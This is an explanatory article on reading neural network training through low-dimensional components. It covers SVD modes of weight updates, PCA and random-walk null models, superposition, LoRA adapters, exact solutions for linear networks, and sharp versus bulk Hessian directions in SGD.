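# Reading how a neural network learns from the path of its low-dimensional components

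## What does it mean to follow a low-dimensional component through training?

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from more or less random weights and changes them a little at a time until the outputs become useful. A large language model has billions of weights, so a full record of its training would hold billions of numbers for each of many moments, too many for anyone to read. Researchers therefore often follow a few quantities instead, such as a handful of directions along which many weights move together. They hope these will explain what the network learned, when and why.

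### Weights, checkpoints and updates

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that came next. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. A gradient step uses these rates to move all the weights a short distance in a direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. Training Pythia-70M, a small public language model with 70 million weights, took 143,000 such steps.

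A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, and the ordered series of checkpoints is a trajectory. The update between two neighbouring checkpoints is vₜ = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ, where θₜ is the list of all weights at checkpoint t. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) used 51 checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which give 50 updates, each covering nearly three thousand gradient steps on average. An update shows only the net change over those steps, so it misses any movement that reversed itself between the two checkpoints.

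### Finding the main directions

Take a network with only three weights and five checkpoints, hence four updates:

| | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Weight 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If weights 1 and 2 always move together in the ratio 3 to 4 while weight 3 moves back and forth, singular value decomposition (SVD) separates these two patterns. It splits a matrix of updates into fixed, perpendicular directions, each with a series of amplitudes that record how far the weights moved along it at each update. The first direction accounts for as much of the squared movement as any single direction can, and each later direction accounts for as much of the remainder as possible.

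Here the leading direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), with amplitude 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 at every update. The other direction is (0, 0, 1), with amplitudes 1, −1, 1, −1. Update 1 is therefore 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 1). The squared amplitudes add up to 100 for the leading direction and 4 for the other, so the leading direction accounts for 100/104, or about 96%, of the squared movement. Two directions are enough to rebuild the whole table, so the matrix has rank two.

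Honarvar applies the same procedure to real networks and calls the fixed directions modes. Only their amplitudes change over time. The modes are computed from the complete trajectory, so they aren't available until the run ends. Their signs are arbitrary, since reversing a direction and all its amplitudes leaves the trajectory unchanged. If two modes account for equal amounts of movement, any rotation of the pair works equally well. The modes also depend on when checkpoints are saved. If we kept only every other checkpoint of the toy network, both remaining updates would be (6, 8, 0), and there would be no back-and-forth mode.

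Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Shlens (2014) calls it "a mainstay of modern data analysis" in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*. PCA is closely related to SVD, and in practice one subtracts each row's mean and then applies SVD, as *Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition* (2024) describes. The explained variance is the share of the total variation that the chosen directions capture.

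Subtracting the means can completely change the result. In the table above, the row means are 3, 4 and 0, so subtracting them leaves only the flicker of weight 3. PCA on the updates then reports (0, 0, 1) as the sole component, with 100% of the variance, and misses the steady drift that made up 96% of the movement. PCA on the checkpoints recovers that drift. If the weights start at zero, the checkpoints are (0, 0, 0), (3, 4, 1), (6, 8, 0), (9, 12, 1) and (12, 16, 0), and the top component is again (0.6, 0.8, 0), now with 99.5% of the variance. A high explained variance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what went into the matrix.

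It also doesn't show whether the movement affected the network's behaviour. Suppose the toy network's output is ten times weight 3. Then the small mode accounts for all of the change in output, and the mode with 96% of the movement has no effect. Honarvar therefore multiplies each mode's amplitude by the sensitivity of the output to movement along that mode, measured at the network's weights at that time. In the networks tested, the modes that accounted for most of the change in output were not necessarily those with the most movement.

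### Activations and features

Activations are the numbers that a network's layers produce while processing a particular input, so they vary with the input, while the weights stay the same. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one output coordinate of a layer and its activation as the value it takes for a given input. A layer with d neurons therefore has a d-dimensional activation space, and each input corresponds to one point in that space.

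Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to features, which are directions in activation space that represent a recognisable property of the input, such as being written in French. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d directions that are all at right angles to each other. It can hold more than d features if some of them are not at right angles, which is called superposition.

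*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 is read as f₁, −1 as f₂, and 0 as neither. This reading fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If each is present independently in 1% of inputs, that happens once in ten thousand inputs, and a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. Linear probes, which are small linear classifiers that researchers train to recover a property from activations, can therefore score badly on a feature that is present and readable by other means.

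Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with colour. If red, green and blue are three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, any mixture of two has its own point. But equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red (one third red and nothing else) lands on the same point as salmon (full red with two thirds each of green and blue). Superposition works as long as few features are active at once.

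*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that training small networks produced such arrangements, including triangles and pentagons, though it was cautious about what would carry over to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, partly because neurons can respond to several things even when there are enough neurons for each thing to have its own. If the hypothesis holds, one direction of weight movement can shift many overlapping features at once, so the number of modes in a training run is a poor guide to the number of things the network learned.

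### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on new data. Ordinarily this can change every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small addition to some of the weight matrices. For a frozen matrix W₀ the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

so the update is a scale times B times A. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the adapter's rank, which the researcher sets far below d and k, and α is a constant. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the update is zero at first and the network begins exactly where it was.

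GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, has matrices of 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million entries each. A rank-1 adapter on such a matrix has only 24,576. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even for GPT-3.

At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. For an input x, the adapter computes the number a · x, multiplies b by that number and the scale, and adds the result to the output. The addition at this matrix therefore always lies along b. The row a is the read vector, which detects an input, and b is the write vector, which is the direction added. With a = (1, 2), b = (3, 1) and a scale of one, the input (1, 1) gives a · x = 3, so the adapter adds (9, 3) to the output. The input (2, −1) gives a · x = 0, so the adapter adds nothing.

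Different pairs of vectors can produce the same adapter. Flipping the sign of both vectors leaves the adapter unchanged, and so does doubling one while halving the other. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), where each adapter has a read vector of 5,120 numbers and a write vector of 17,408, had to score every direction with both signs and keep the better result. Anyone comparing vectors from separate training runs needs a convention for choosing among equivalent pairs.

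### What researchers follow

Modes, output coordinates, adapter vectors and individual features are all low-dimensional components, but following each one shows something different about training. A mode describes how the weights move. Each mode is derived from one run, and Honarvar did not test whether the same modes recur in other runs.

Output coordinates avoid that difficulty. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) describes each checkpoint by the probabilities it assigns to the possible labels of a fixed set of images. Any network that classifies the same images can be placed in the same space, whatever its architecture. With 50,000 images and ten labels, the space has 450,000 dimensions, so it too needs a PCA-like reduction to be visualized. Because the coordinates describe only outputs, they don't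 show which internal parts of a network produced them.

With adapters, the researcher chooses a small number of dimensions before training. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put a rank-1 adapter on each of 448 matrices in a language model, which gives 448 numbers to read at each position in a text. If the adapted model behaves as desired, a small change was enough, but ordinary training, which can change every weight, might have made a larger one.

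Features are the most interpretable components, but they are also the hardest to follow. Barez and colleagues point out that the directions a network uses can shift during training, so a feature found at one checkpoint can't automatically be matched to one at the next. One remedy is a crosscoder, a dictionary of features trained on several checkpoints at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used one to trace features that first detected particular word fragments and later detected grammatical categories, a change that continued even after the model's accuracy had stopped rising.

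### The trajectory as a thing to explain and as a tool

Most research on the internals of neural networks examines finished models. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, likens this to anatomy and the study of checkpoints to embryology. Barez and colleagues distinguish two reasons to study checkpoints. Researchers may want to explain the trajectory itself, such as the order in which features form or why an ability appears when it does, or they may use the trajectory to settle a question about the model.

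Their example of using the tool concerns induction heads, components of a language model that continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, these heads raise the probability of B when A appears again. Removing them from a finished model shows that the model needs them now, but not that their formation gave the model its ability to learn from context. Catherine Olsson and colleagues tested this stronger claim with an experiment whose evidence could not have come from the final checkpoint alone. They altered the architecture so that the mechanism could form within a single layer. One-layer models then developed the ability, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models developed it earlier.

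### Three demands on a usable account

For either purpose, an account built on a few components should show when something changed and which component produced which change in behaviour, and it should support a prediction or an intervention.

The timing of a change in a network's behaviour is weak evidence for when any one component changed. The average loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly. Barez and colleagues also describe gradual changes in many components combining to produce a sudden jump in behaviour.

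To attribute a change in behaviour to a component, researchers have to alter the component and observe the effect. They also need a matched control, a comparison that keeps the component's size or statistics but destroys the structure thought to matter. Without one, any disturbance of the same size might have had the same effect. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale. At the lowest level, a decoder can recover a trace of the feature from the activations. Higher up, researchers have identified the feature's direction, and higher still, an intervention on it changes behaviour through the claimed route. At the highest level, the account correctly predicts cases that weren't used to build it. Explained variance alone can support only claims at the lower levels.

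Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) support the demand for prediction or intervention in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, arguing that the field should judge its findings by the decisions they make possible. They ask how precisely a study specifies an action and whether anyone has tested that the action helps. They do not ask this of every exploratory study, which would be a poor rule. Still, existing work meets the demand for prediction or intervention less often than any other. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of behaviour is retrospective: researchers study the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it, and then go back through the saved checkpoints. A mode extracted from a finished run is necessarily retrospective too.

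## In which networks can learning be described exactly by a few variables?

The clearest case is a linear network, which multiplies its input x by one weight matrix after another and does nothing else. With two layers, its output is W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but two layers learn it differently. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) describes the whole course of this learning with one equation for each pattern in the data.

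### One equation per mode

The derivation requires whitened inputs, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With squared-error loss, the training data then affect the weights only through the correlation matrix between inputs and target outputs. SVD splits this matrix into singular modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its singular value s gives the strength of the link. These modes come from the data and exist before training starts, whereas Honarvar's modes come from the weights of a completed run.

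If the starting weights line up with these patterns, the modes don't interfere with one another. Each has one number p in the first layer and one number q in the second, and the strength the network has learned for that mode is a = pq. The mode contributes ½(s − a)² to the loss. Gradient descent with very small steps then gives

τ dp/dt = q(s − a) and τ dq/dt = p(s − a)

where τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. By the product rule,

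τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a)

If the layers start out balanced, with p = q, they stay equal, so p² and q² are both equal to a. This leaves a single variable:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Starting from a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

which is an S-shaped curve. At first a is close to zero, so growth is slow even though the error is large. Each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight, and when both are tiny neither can move much. As they grow they speed each other up, until a passes s/2 and the shrinking error slows them down again.

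A mode reaches half its final strength at time (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.01, this takes about 0.95τ for s = 3 and 2.3τ for s = 1. The table gives the share of each mode that the network has learned.

| Time | Mode with s = 3 | Mode with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.5τ | 6% | 3% |
| 0.95τ | 50% | 6% |
| 1.5τ | 96% | 17% |
| 2.3τ | 100% | 50% |
| 3.5τ | 100% | 92% |

The network nearly finishes learning the strong mode before it has learned much of the weak one. Starting at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 would move the halfway points to 1.7τ and 4.6τ, but each rise would stay just as steep, so smaller starting weights separate the stages more clearly.

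A one-layer network has no slow start. Its equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and both modes reach half strength at about 0.69τ. Adding layers beyond two makes the start slower. For L balanced layers the equation becomes τ da/dt = L a^(2−2/L) (s − a), so at a = 0.01, a grows only about a third as fast in a three-layer network as in a two-layer one.

In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with small random starting weights stayed close to the predicted curves, although nobody had aligned their modes in advance. Networks with a tanh function between the layers also stayed close to the curves, with some delay. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), the same three researchers applied the result to networks that learn the properties of living things. Broad distinctions, such as animal or plant, have larger singular values than narrow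 ones, such as bird or fish, so the networks learn the broad ones first.

### How many steps add up to a smooth curve

With two modes, the loss falls in two visible steps, but with many modes the steps can disappear. Suppose the singular values are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and every mode starts at 0.0001. The tenth mode takes about 22τ to go from 10% to 90% of its final strength, but the eleventh reaches half strength only 3τ after the tenth does. When the tenth mode is at half strength, nine modes, from the eighth to the sixteenth, are between 10% and 90%. Once the network has learned the first k modes, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/k, so the total loss declines gradually even though each mode follows its own S-curve.

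*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) tested this account on a nonlinear network. Each input specified one of five tasks and contained 32 bits. For each task, the network had to output whether the number of ones among a different set of three bits was odd or even. Some tasks were much more common than others. In the paper's model, learning on every task follows the same S-curve as a singular mode, and the task's frequency helps set the speed.

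The model has the right answer to each task built in and only has to scale it up, whereas a real network must learn which bits matter. Nam and colleagues accounted for this with one constant, which slowed the model's learning by a factor of 22. They fitted it to a network trained on a single task. With no further fitting, the model predicted when a two-layer network would acquire each of the five skills, and they report a similar result for a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. However, the model can treat the skills separately because each input belonged to exactly one task.

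Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a related result without building in the answers or the separation. They trained a two-layer nonlinear network to imitate a target network whose neurons each responded to a different direction in random Gaussian data. The trained network recovered each direction abruptly, at a time that depended on the corresponding target neuron's weight in the output, while the total loss fell smoothly as a power of time. But when the number of directions grows without limit, no finite set of summary variables describes the training. Ren and colleagues could follow it only because the directions evolve almost independently. So even if each thing a network learns follows a simple equation, there may be too many equations to call the whole process low-dimensional.

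### Quantities that affect learning but not the output

The single equation for a depends on the assumption that p = q. If one network starts learning a mode with s = 1 from p = q = 0.1, and another starts from p = 1 and q = 0.01, both have a = 0.01 and therefore identical initial outputs. But p² + q² is 0.02 in the first and about 1 in the second, so the second starts learning 50 times faster. It reaches half strength at about 0.6τ, compared with 2.3τ for the first. The difference p² − q² stays constant throughout training and affects the output only through the speed of learning.

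Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, found a larger set of such hidden quantities in recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a signal over time by feeding its neurons' activity back into them. In the simplest version they studied, the matrix that controls this feedback has rank one, and four vectors define the whole network:

- m, along which the input enters
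- v, which reads the current activity
- u, along which the feedback returns
- z, which reads out the answer

Each vector has as many entries as the network has neurons, but the activity moves only along m and u, and the network uses it only through its dot products with v and z. The output therefore depends on four overlaps, which are scaled dot products: z with m, z with u, v with m, and v with u. Ger and Barak call these overlaps loss-visible.

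The four overlaps that determine the network's output are not enough to describe learning. A gradient step moves m by a combination of z and v, so the change in the overlap of z with m depends on the length of z and its overlap with v. The full equations need six more quantities: the overlaps of m with u and of z with v, and the squared lengths of all four vectors. These six are loss-invisible, meaning that changing them while holding the other four fixed does not change the output. All ten together predict the path of learning exactly in the limit of very small steps. In a simulated network of 500 neurons, they reproduced the loss curve of ordinary training, while gradient descent on the four overlaps alone produced a different curve.

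Ger and Barak then built two networks with the same visible overlaps but different invisible ones. Their outputs matched, even with noise added to the input, so measuring their behaviour without training them could not have distinguished them. When training began, the networks diverged from each other, and only one network's loss stalled on a plateau.

Whether the invisible quantities also record past training depends on the learning rule. Ger and Barak trained a linear network on task A, then on task B, then on A again. Under plain gradient descent, all ten quantities returned to their earlier values. They returned because the matrix zzᵀ + vvᵀ − mmᵀ − uuᵀ stays constant during training, a conservation law like the one for p² − q². In this task, the law ties the invisible quantities to the visible ones. Adding noise to the target outputs broke the law, and the invisible quantities drifted.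 Training with Adam, a widely used optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that adjusts the step size for each weight, also broke it. After retraining on A, the invisible quantities then differed from their earlier values.

Nonlinear networks can retain their history more easily. Adding an S-shaped activation function makes three of the six invisible quantities visible, which removes the conservation law. Ger and Barak trained ten pairs of identical networks on different first tasks and then on the same final task. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the first task from the overlaps. With a little noise added to the overlaps, the classifier did no better than chance using the visible ones, but it could still identify the first task from the three invisible ones. They ran this experiment on the ten equations, not on full networks, so it shows more about what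 the theory permits than about what happens in ordinary training.

The number of quantities doesn't depend on the number of neurons, but it grows with the square of the rank. A rank-2 linear network needs 21 quantities, of which nine are visible. A rank-10 network with one input and one output would need 253.

### When trajectories have few dimensions

Most researchers need less than an exact equation, and often only want to know whether a few directions will capture most of a trajectory. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, answered this for linear regression, a one-layer linear model they chose partly because its outputs during training follow paths similar to those of deep networks. They asked how many principal components capture 95% of the variance in the models' errors across many runs from random starting weights.

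Each gradient step multiplies the error along a given direction by 1 − αλ, where α is the learning rate and λ is the variance of the inputs along that direction (strictly, an eigenvalue of the input correlation matrix). Suppose there are three directions with λ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and α = 0.5. After ten steps, 0.1% of the error remains along the first, 60% along the second and 95% along the third. The model has hardly moved along the third direction, so the first two are enough to describe the run.

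The number of dimensions also depends on the size of the true weights relative to the random starting weights, and on the number of training steps. If the starting weights are large, the runs begin with quite different predictions, and their paths spread out in many directions. Mao and colleagues found a continuous range of settings that needed fewer than three dimensions when the true weights were at least about nine times as large as the starting weights. Longer training usually adds dimensions, because the slow directions eventually move too. But when the starting weights are small and these eigenvalues fall off slowly, long runs can need fewer dimensions than short ones, because they all end up fitting the data.

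In this model, the differences in learning speed come from the inputs. In the two-layer network of Saxe and colleagues, every input direction has the same variance, and the differences come from how strongly each direction is linked to the output. Either cause can produce a low-dimensional trajectory, so finding such a trajectory doesn't show which cause produced it.

### Which assumptions fail in practical networks

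The three theories simplify different things:

| | Two-layer linear network | Rank-1 recurrent network | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Linear | Linear, or one particular S-shaped function | Linear |
| Inputs | Whitened | Any single signal | Eigenvalues fall geometrically |
| Starting weights | Small, balanced and aligned | Any if linear, Gaussian if not | Gaussian |
| Training | Very small gradient steps | Very small gradient steps | Gradient descent, with or without random batches |

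Real inputs are not white. Mao and colleagues measured the eigenvalues for image pixels, a language model's representations of text and recordings of birds, and found a very large range in all three. For such inputs, the order of learning depends on the variance of the inputs as well as the strength of their link to the output.

Balanced layers are also a special case. According to *Position* (2025), as the imbalance grows, the network behaves increasingly like a one-layer model and stops learning in stages. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives exact solutions for unbalanced layers, but these solutions still require white inputs and the same imbalance in every mode.

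For the nonlinear recurrent network, the theory assumes that the entries of the four vectors are drawn from a joint Gaussian distribution. Ger and Barak checked this in a network of 1,000 neurons that had to remember the sign of the last pulse it received. At a learning rate of 0.05, the entries stayed close to Gaussian and the ten equations matched the simulation. At 0.5, the entries did not stay close to Gaussian and the predictions failed. The predictions also failed with Adam, which is a more serious limitation because so many practical networks are trained with it.

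The choice of optimizer can reverse the order of learning. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines Muon, an optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model. Muon is designed to make each weight matrix's update the same size in every direction. In a simplified version applied to the two-layer linear network, p and q therefore grow at the same constant speed in every mode, and a grows as the square of time. A mode finishes after a time proportional to √s, so the weak mode with s = 1 finishes before the strong one with s = 3.

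Dragutinović and colleagues saw a related effect in a nonlinear image classifier. They added a bright pixel, whose position also indicated the digit, to pictures of handwritten digits. They then tested the classifier on pictures in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit. Its answer matched the handwritten digit more often than the pixel after training with ordinary gradient descent on random batches, but matched the pixel more often after training with Muon on the same pictures.

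Linearity is the hardest assumption to do without, and no practical network satisfies it. A nonlinear network generally has no fixed set of modes that evolve separately. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that, without superposition, their networks learned features one after another, at a pace that depended on the data. With superposition, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time whatever the data, and training was up to ten times faster. Researchers have proved that nonlinear networks learn in stages, but only for certain settings, such as two-layer networks with particular training data. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), whether deeper networks do so throughout training is still an open problem.

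## Do a network's weights move in only a few directions as it trains?

The exact theories cover almost no practical networks, so researchers have had to measure how the weights of real ones move. Two early studies, from 2017 and 2018, suggested that most of the movement is in a few directions, but later work found a serious problem with each study.

### Two early findings

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, wanted to plot a network's path through weight space in two dimensions. They trained VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded the weights after every pass through the data. When they plotted such paths along two random directions, the weights hardly seemed to move. This is weak evidence about the path, because two random directions in a space of a million dimensions typically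 have a cosine of about 0.0008, so a random direction misses nearly all of any path through a few hundred checkpoints.

PCA did far better, with its top two directions capturing between 40% and 90% of the variation, depending on the training settings. Li and colleagues concluded that the paths are extremely low-dimensional. They suggested that the loss has large, nearly convex regions, which draw the weights towards a nearby minimum.

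Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, studied the gradient instead of the path and compared it with the curvature of the loss. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as the weights move. It is high across a narrow valley and low along its floor. The eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. Earlier studies had found that a classifier's loss curves very sharply in a few directions, about as many as there are classes, and is nearly flat in the rest, known as the bulk.

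Gur-Ari and colleagues measured what share of the gradient's squared length lay in the k sharpest directions, where k is the number of classes. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, this share was small at first but soon rose close to 1. The subspace spanned by the ten sharpest directions at one step still overlapped substantially with the one hundreds of steps later, while the next ten directions changed quickly.

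A small gradient step with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where g is the gradient. If ten directions account for nearly all of ‖g‖², a step restricted to those ten should lower the loss almost as much as the full step. Learning might then happen in a tiny subspace that changes slowly.

### Why a random walk also looks low-dimensional

A high share of variance in two components isn't good evidence of structure, because aimless movement also produces a high share. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved this in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* for a walk of n independent random steps in a space with far more than n dimensions. For simplicity, let the steps have an average squared length of 1.

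In so large a space, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another. The position xₛ after s steps is the sum of the first s steps, so only the steps that two positions share contribute to their dot product:

xₛ · xₜ ≈ min(s, t)

The positions after 10 and 25 steps have a dot product of about 10, whichever way the walk went. Apart from a correction for the mean position, PCA uses only the dot products between positions to calculate how much variance each component has and how the component changes over time. Both are therefore nearly the same for every such walk.

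The inverse of this table of dot products is easier to work with. Away from the ends of the walk, it doubles each value in a time series and subtracts the two neighbouring values. For a cosine wave this gives

2 cos(ωt) − cos(ω(t − 1)) − cos(ω(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos ω) cos(ωt)

The result is the same cosine multiplied by a constant, so cosines are the eigenvectors. The ones that fit a walk of n steps have ω = πk/n, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Inverting the constant gives the variance of component k, which is 1/(2(1 − cos(πk/n))), or about n²/(π²k²) when k is much smaller than n. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the total is about n²/6, and component k has a share of

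6/(π²k²)

In a random walk, the first component holds 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first 12 hold 95%. These shares don't depend on the number of steps or dimensions when the walk is long, and the first component already holds 61% in a walk with only 51 checkpoints, as many as Honarvar used. Slow patterns dominate because neighbouring positions on a walk are close together while its two ends are far apart.

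During the walk, the first component goes through half a cycle of its cosine and the second through a full cycle. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Other pairs give more elaborate loops, and all are Lissajous curves, the figures that two oscillations trace when plotted against each other. Since a random walk produces a smooth arc in a PCA plot, such an arc is not by itself evidence that a network changed course halfway through training. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched the formula closely. The result also holds when some directions are noisier than others, provided the noise covers many more directions than there are steps.

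This concentration comes entirely from adding up the updates. The updates in a random walk are perpendicular and about equal in length, so applying SVD to 50 of them gives 50 modes, each with about 2% of the squared movement. Updates are therefore a better test of structure than positions. But if the learning rate falls during training, the larger early updates will account for larger shares of the movement even when their directions are random.

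### What a real trajectory has to show

A plain random walk has 76% of its variance in two components. Li and colleagues reported 40% to 90% for their training paths, so some of those paths were less concentrated than a random walk. The comparison is rough because they lowered the learning rate during training, and a walk with uneven steps has somewhat different percentages. Still, their percentages alone can't establish that training is low-dimensional.

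A steady drift raises the first component's share of the variance. If every step of a 1,000-step random walk also includes the same small push, one-tenth as long as the random part, the first component's share rises from 61% to about 93%. The remaining components still look like those of a random walk. A very high share for the first component may therefore mean only that the weights kept moving in the same direction.

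Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found this pattern in ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. They trained it for 150,000 steps on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and applied PCA to 1,500 consecutive steps from the beginning, middle and end of the run. The variances of the components generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, especially at the end. The projected paths from the middle of training were almost identical to Lissajous curves. The network reached 71% accuracy on validation images, so a network can learn while its path resembles a random walk. The useful movement was presumably in the drift, or in components too small to rank highly in PCA.

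They also analysed a random walk in a bowl-shaped loss, where each step includes a pull back towards the minimum. At first the walk behaves like a free one. Once the pull balances the noise, the walk stays at a roughly fixed distance from the minimum, and the variance spreads more evenly over the components. A linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 behaved this way by the middle of training. If the bowl is sharper in some directions than others, the walk settles soonest in the sharp directions and keeps wandering in the flat ones, which eventually dominate the PCA. So PCA of a path tends to pick out flat directions, whereas Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the gradient points along sharp ones.

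A trajectory differs from this null model only if its later components explain more of the variance than the expected 6/(π²k²) for component k, or if the components' time courses aren't cosines, for instance because they change abruptly at one checkpoint. The random walk used for comparison should have the same step sizes and momentum as the real run. Another test is to train again from the same starting weights with the data in a different order and check whether the two runs share their main directions, since two independent random walks would not. PCA of a network's outputs calls for similar caution.

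### Sharp directions and useful directions

Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that a network could learn within its sharpest directions. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tried to train networks within those directions. They used three small classifiers: a fully connected network on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 sentences that it had to label as positive or negative. They trained each with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using random batches of 50 examples.

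At every step, Song and colleagues measured alignment, the length of the gradient's projection onto the k sharpest directions divided by the gradient's full length. Once a running average of this ratio passed 0.95, when those directions held about 90% of the squared gradient, they changed the update rule in one of two ways. Dom-SGD kept only the part of each update in the sharp directions, which they recalculated at every step. Bulk-SGD removed that part.

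Under Dom-SGD, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. Under Bulk-SGD, it fell about as fast as under ordinary SGD, even though most of each update was removed. At the time of the switch, training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so both still had plenty to learn.

A loss with two weights shows how this can happen. Song and colleagues used L = ½(1000x² + y²), a valley that is sharp along x and slopes gently along y. They imitated random batches by adding 100xy to the loss on half the steps and subtracting it on the other half, with a learning rate of 0.0001. At the point (0.01, 0.5), close to the valley floor, the two directions compare as follows:

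| | Sharp direction (x) | Flat direction (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 0.5 |
| Share of squared gradient | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| Contribution to the loss | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Average change in loss from one step in this direction only | +0.003 | −0.000025 |

The noise moves x to either 0.004 or 0.014. The average, 0.009, is slightly closer to the minimum, but the loss depends on x², and the average of x² rises. The sharp direction has almost all the gradient, yet a step along it raises the loss on average. Progress along y is tiny but accumulates over thousands of steps. The simple argument from ‖g‖² fails because it leaves out noise and curvature.

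To test whether noise causes the alignment, Song and colleagues trained the digit classifier with SGD for 20,000 steps, then switched to gradient descent on the full dataset, which removes the noise. Alignment quickly fell to near 0, and it quickly rose to near 1 when they made the opposite switch. In runs that used one method throughout, SGD and full-dataset gradient descent took closely matching paths through weight space despite their very different alignment, so the gradient's direction at one moment was a poor guide to where the weights were going.

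A large learning rate can also cause this alignment, even in full-batch gradient descent, which has no minibatch noise. The updates align with the sharp directions because the weights start bouncing between the walls of the valley. This begins when the highest curvature reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. At that curvature, a gradient step lands as far past the valley floor as it started from it. Here too, restricting the updates to the sharp directions stopped progress.

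Adam's updates are less aligned with the sharp directions to begin with, but Song and colleagues again found that those directions alone were not enough for training. They also measured the ratio of the size of each optimizer's steps to the size of the gradient, separately for the sharp directions and the bulk. For the transformer, plain gradient descent had a ratio of 0.01 in both. Adam with momentum averaged 0.0004 in the sharp directions and 2.66 in the bulk, and it trained much faster. Across their experiments, faster training went with a higher ratio in the bulk.

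Other experiments support the split but show that the sharp directions still matter for stability. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained with Bulk-SGD from the start often did as well as or better than those trained with SGD, but the loss frequently diverged at larger learning rates. *BSFA* (2025) reports that changing the size of the sharp updates mainly affected stability, and changing that of the bulk updates mainly affected speed. The split also appears when several machines train copies of a network separately and periodically average them. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026), updates from the bulk alone closely matched the standard method, but updates from the sharp directions alone did not sustain training.

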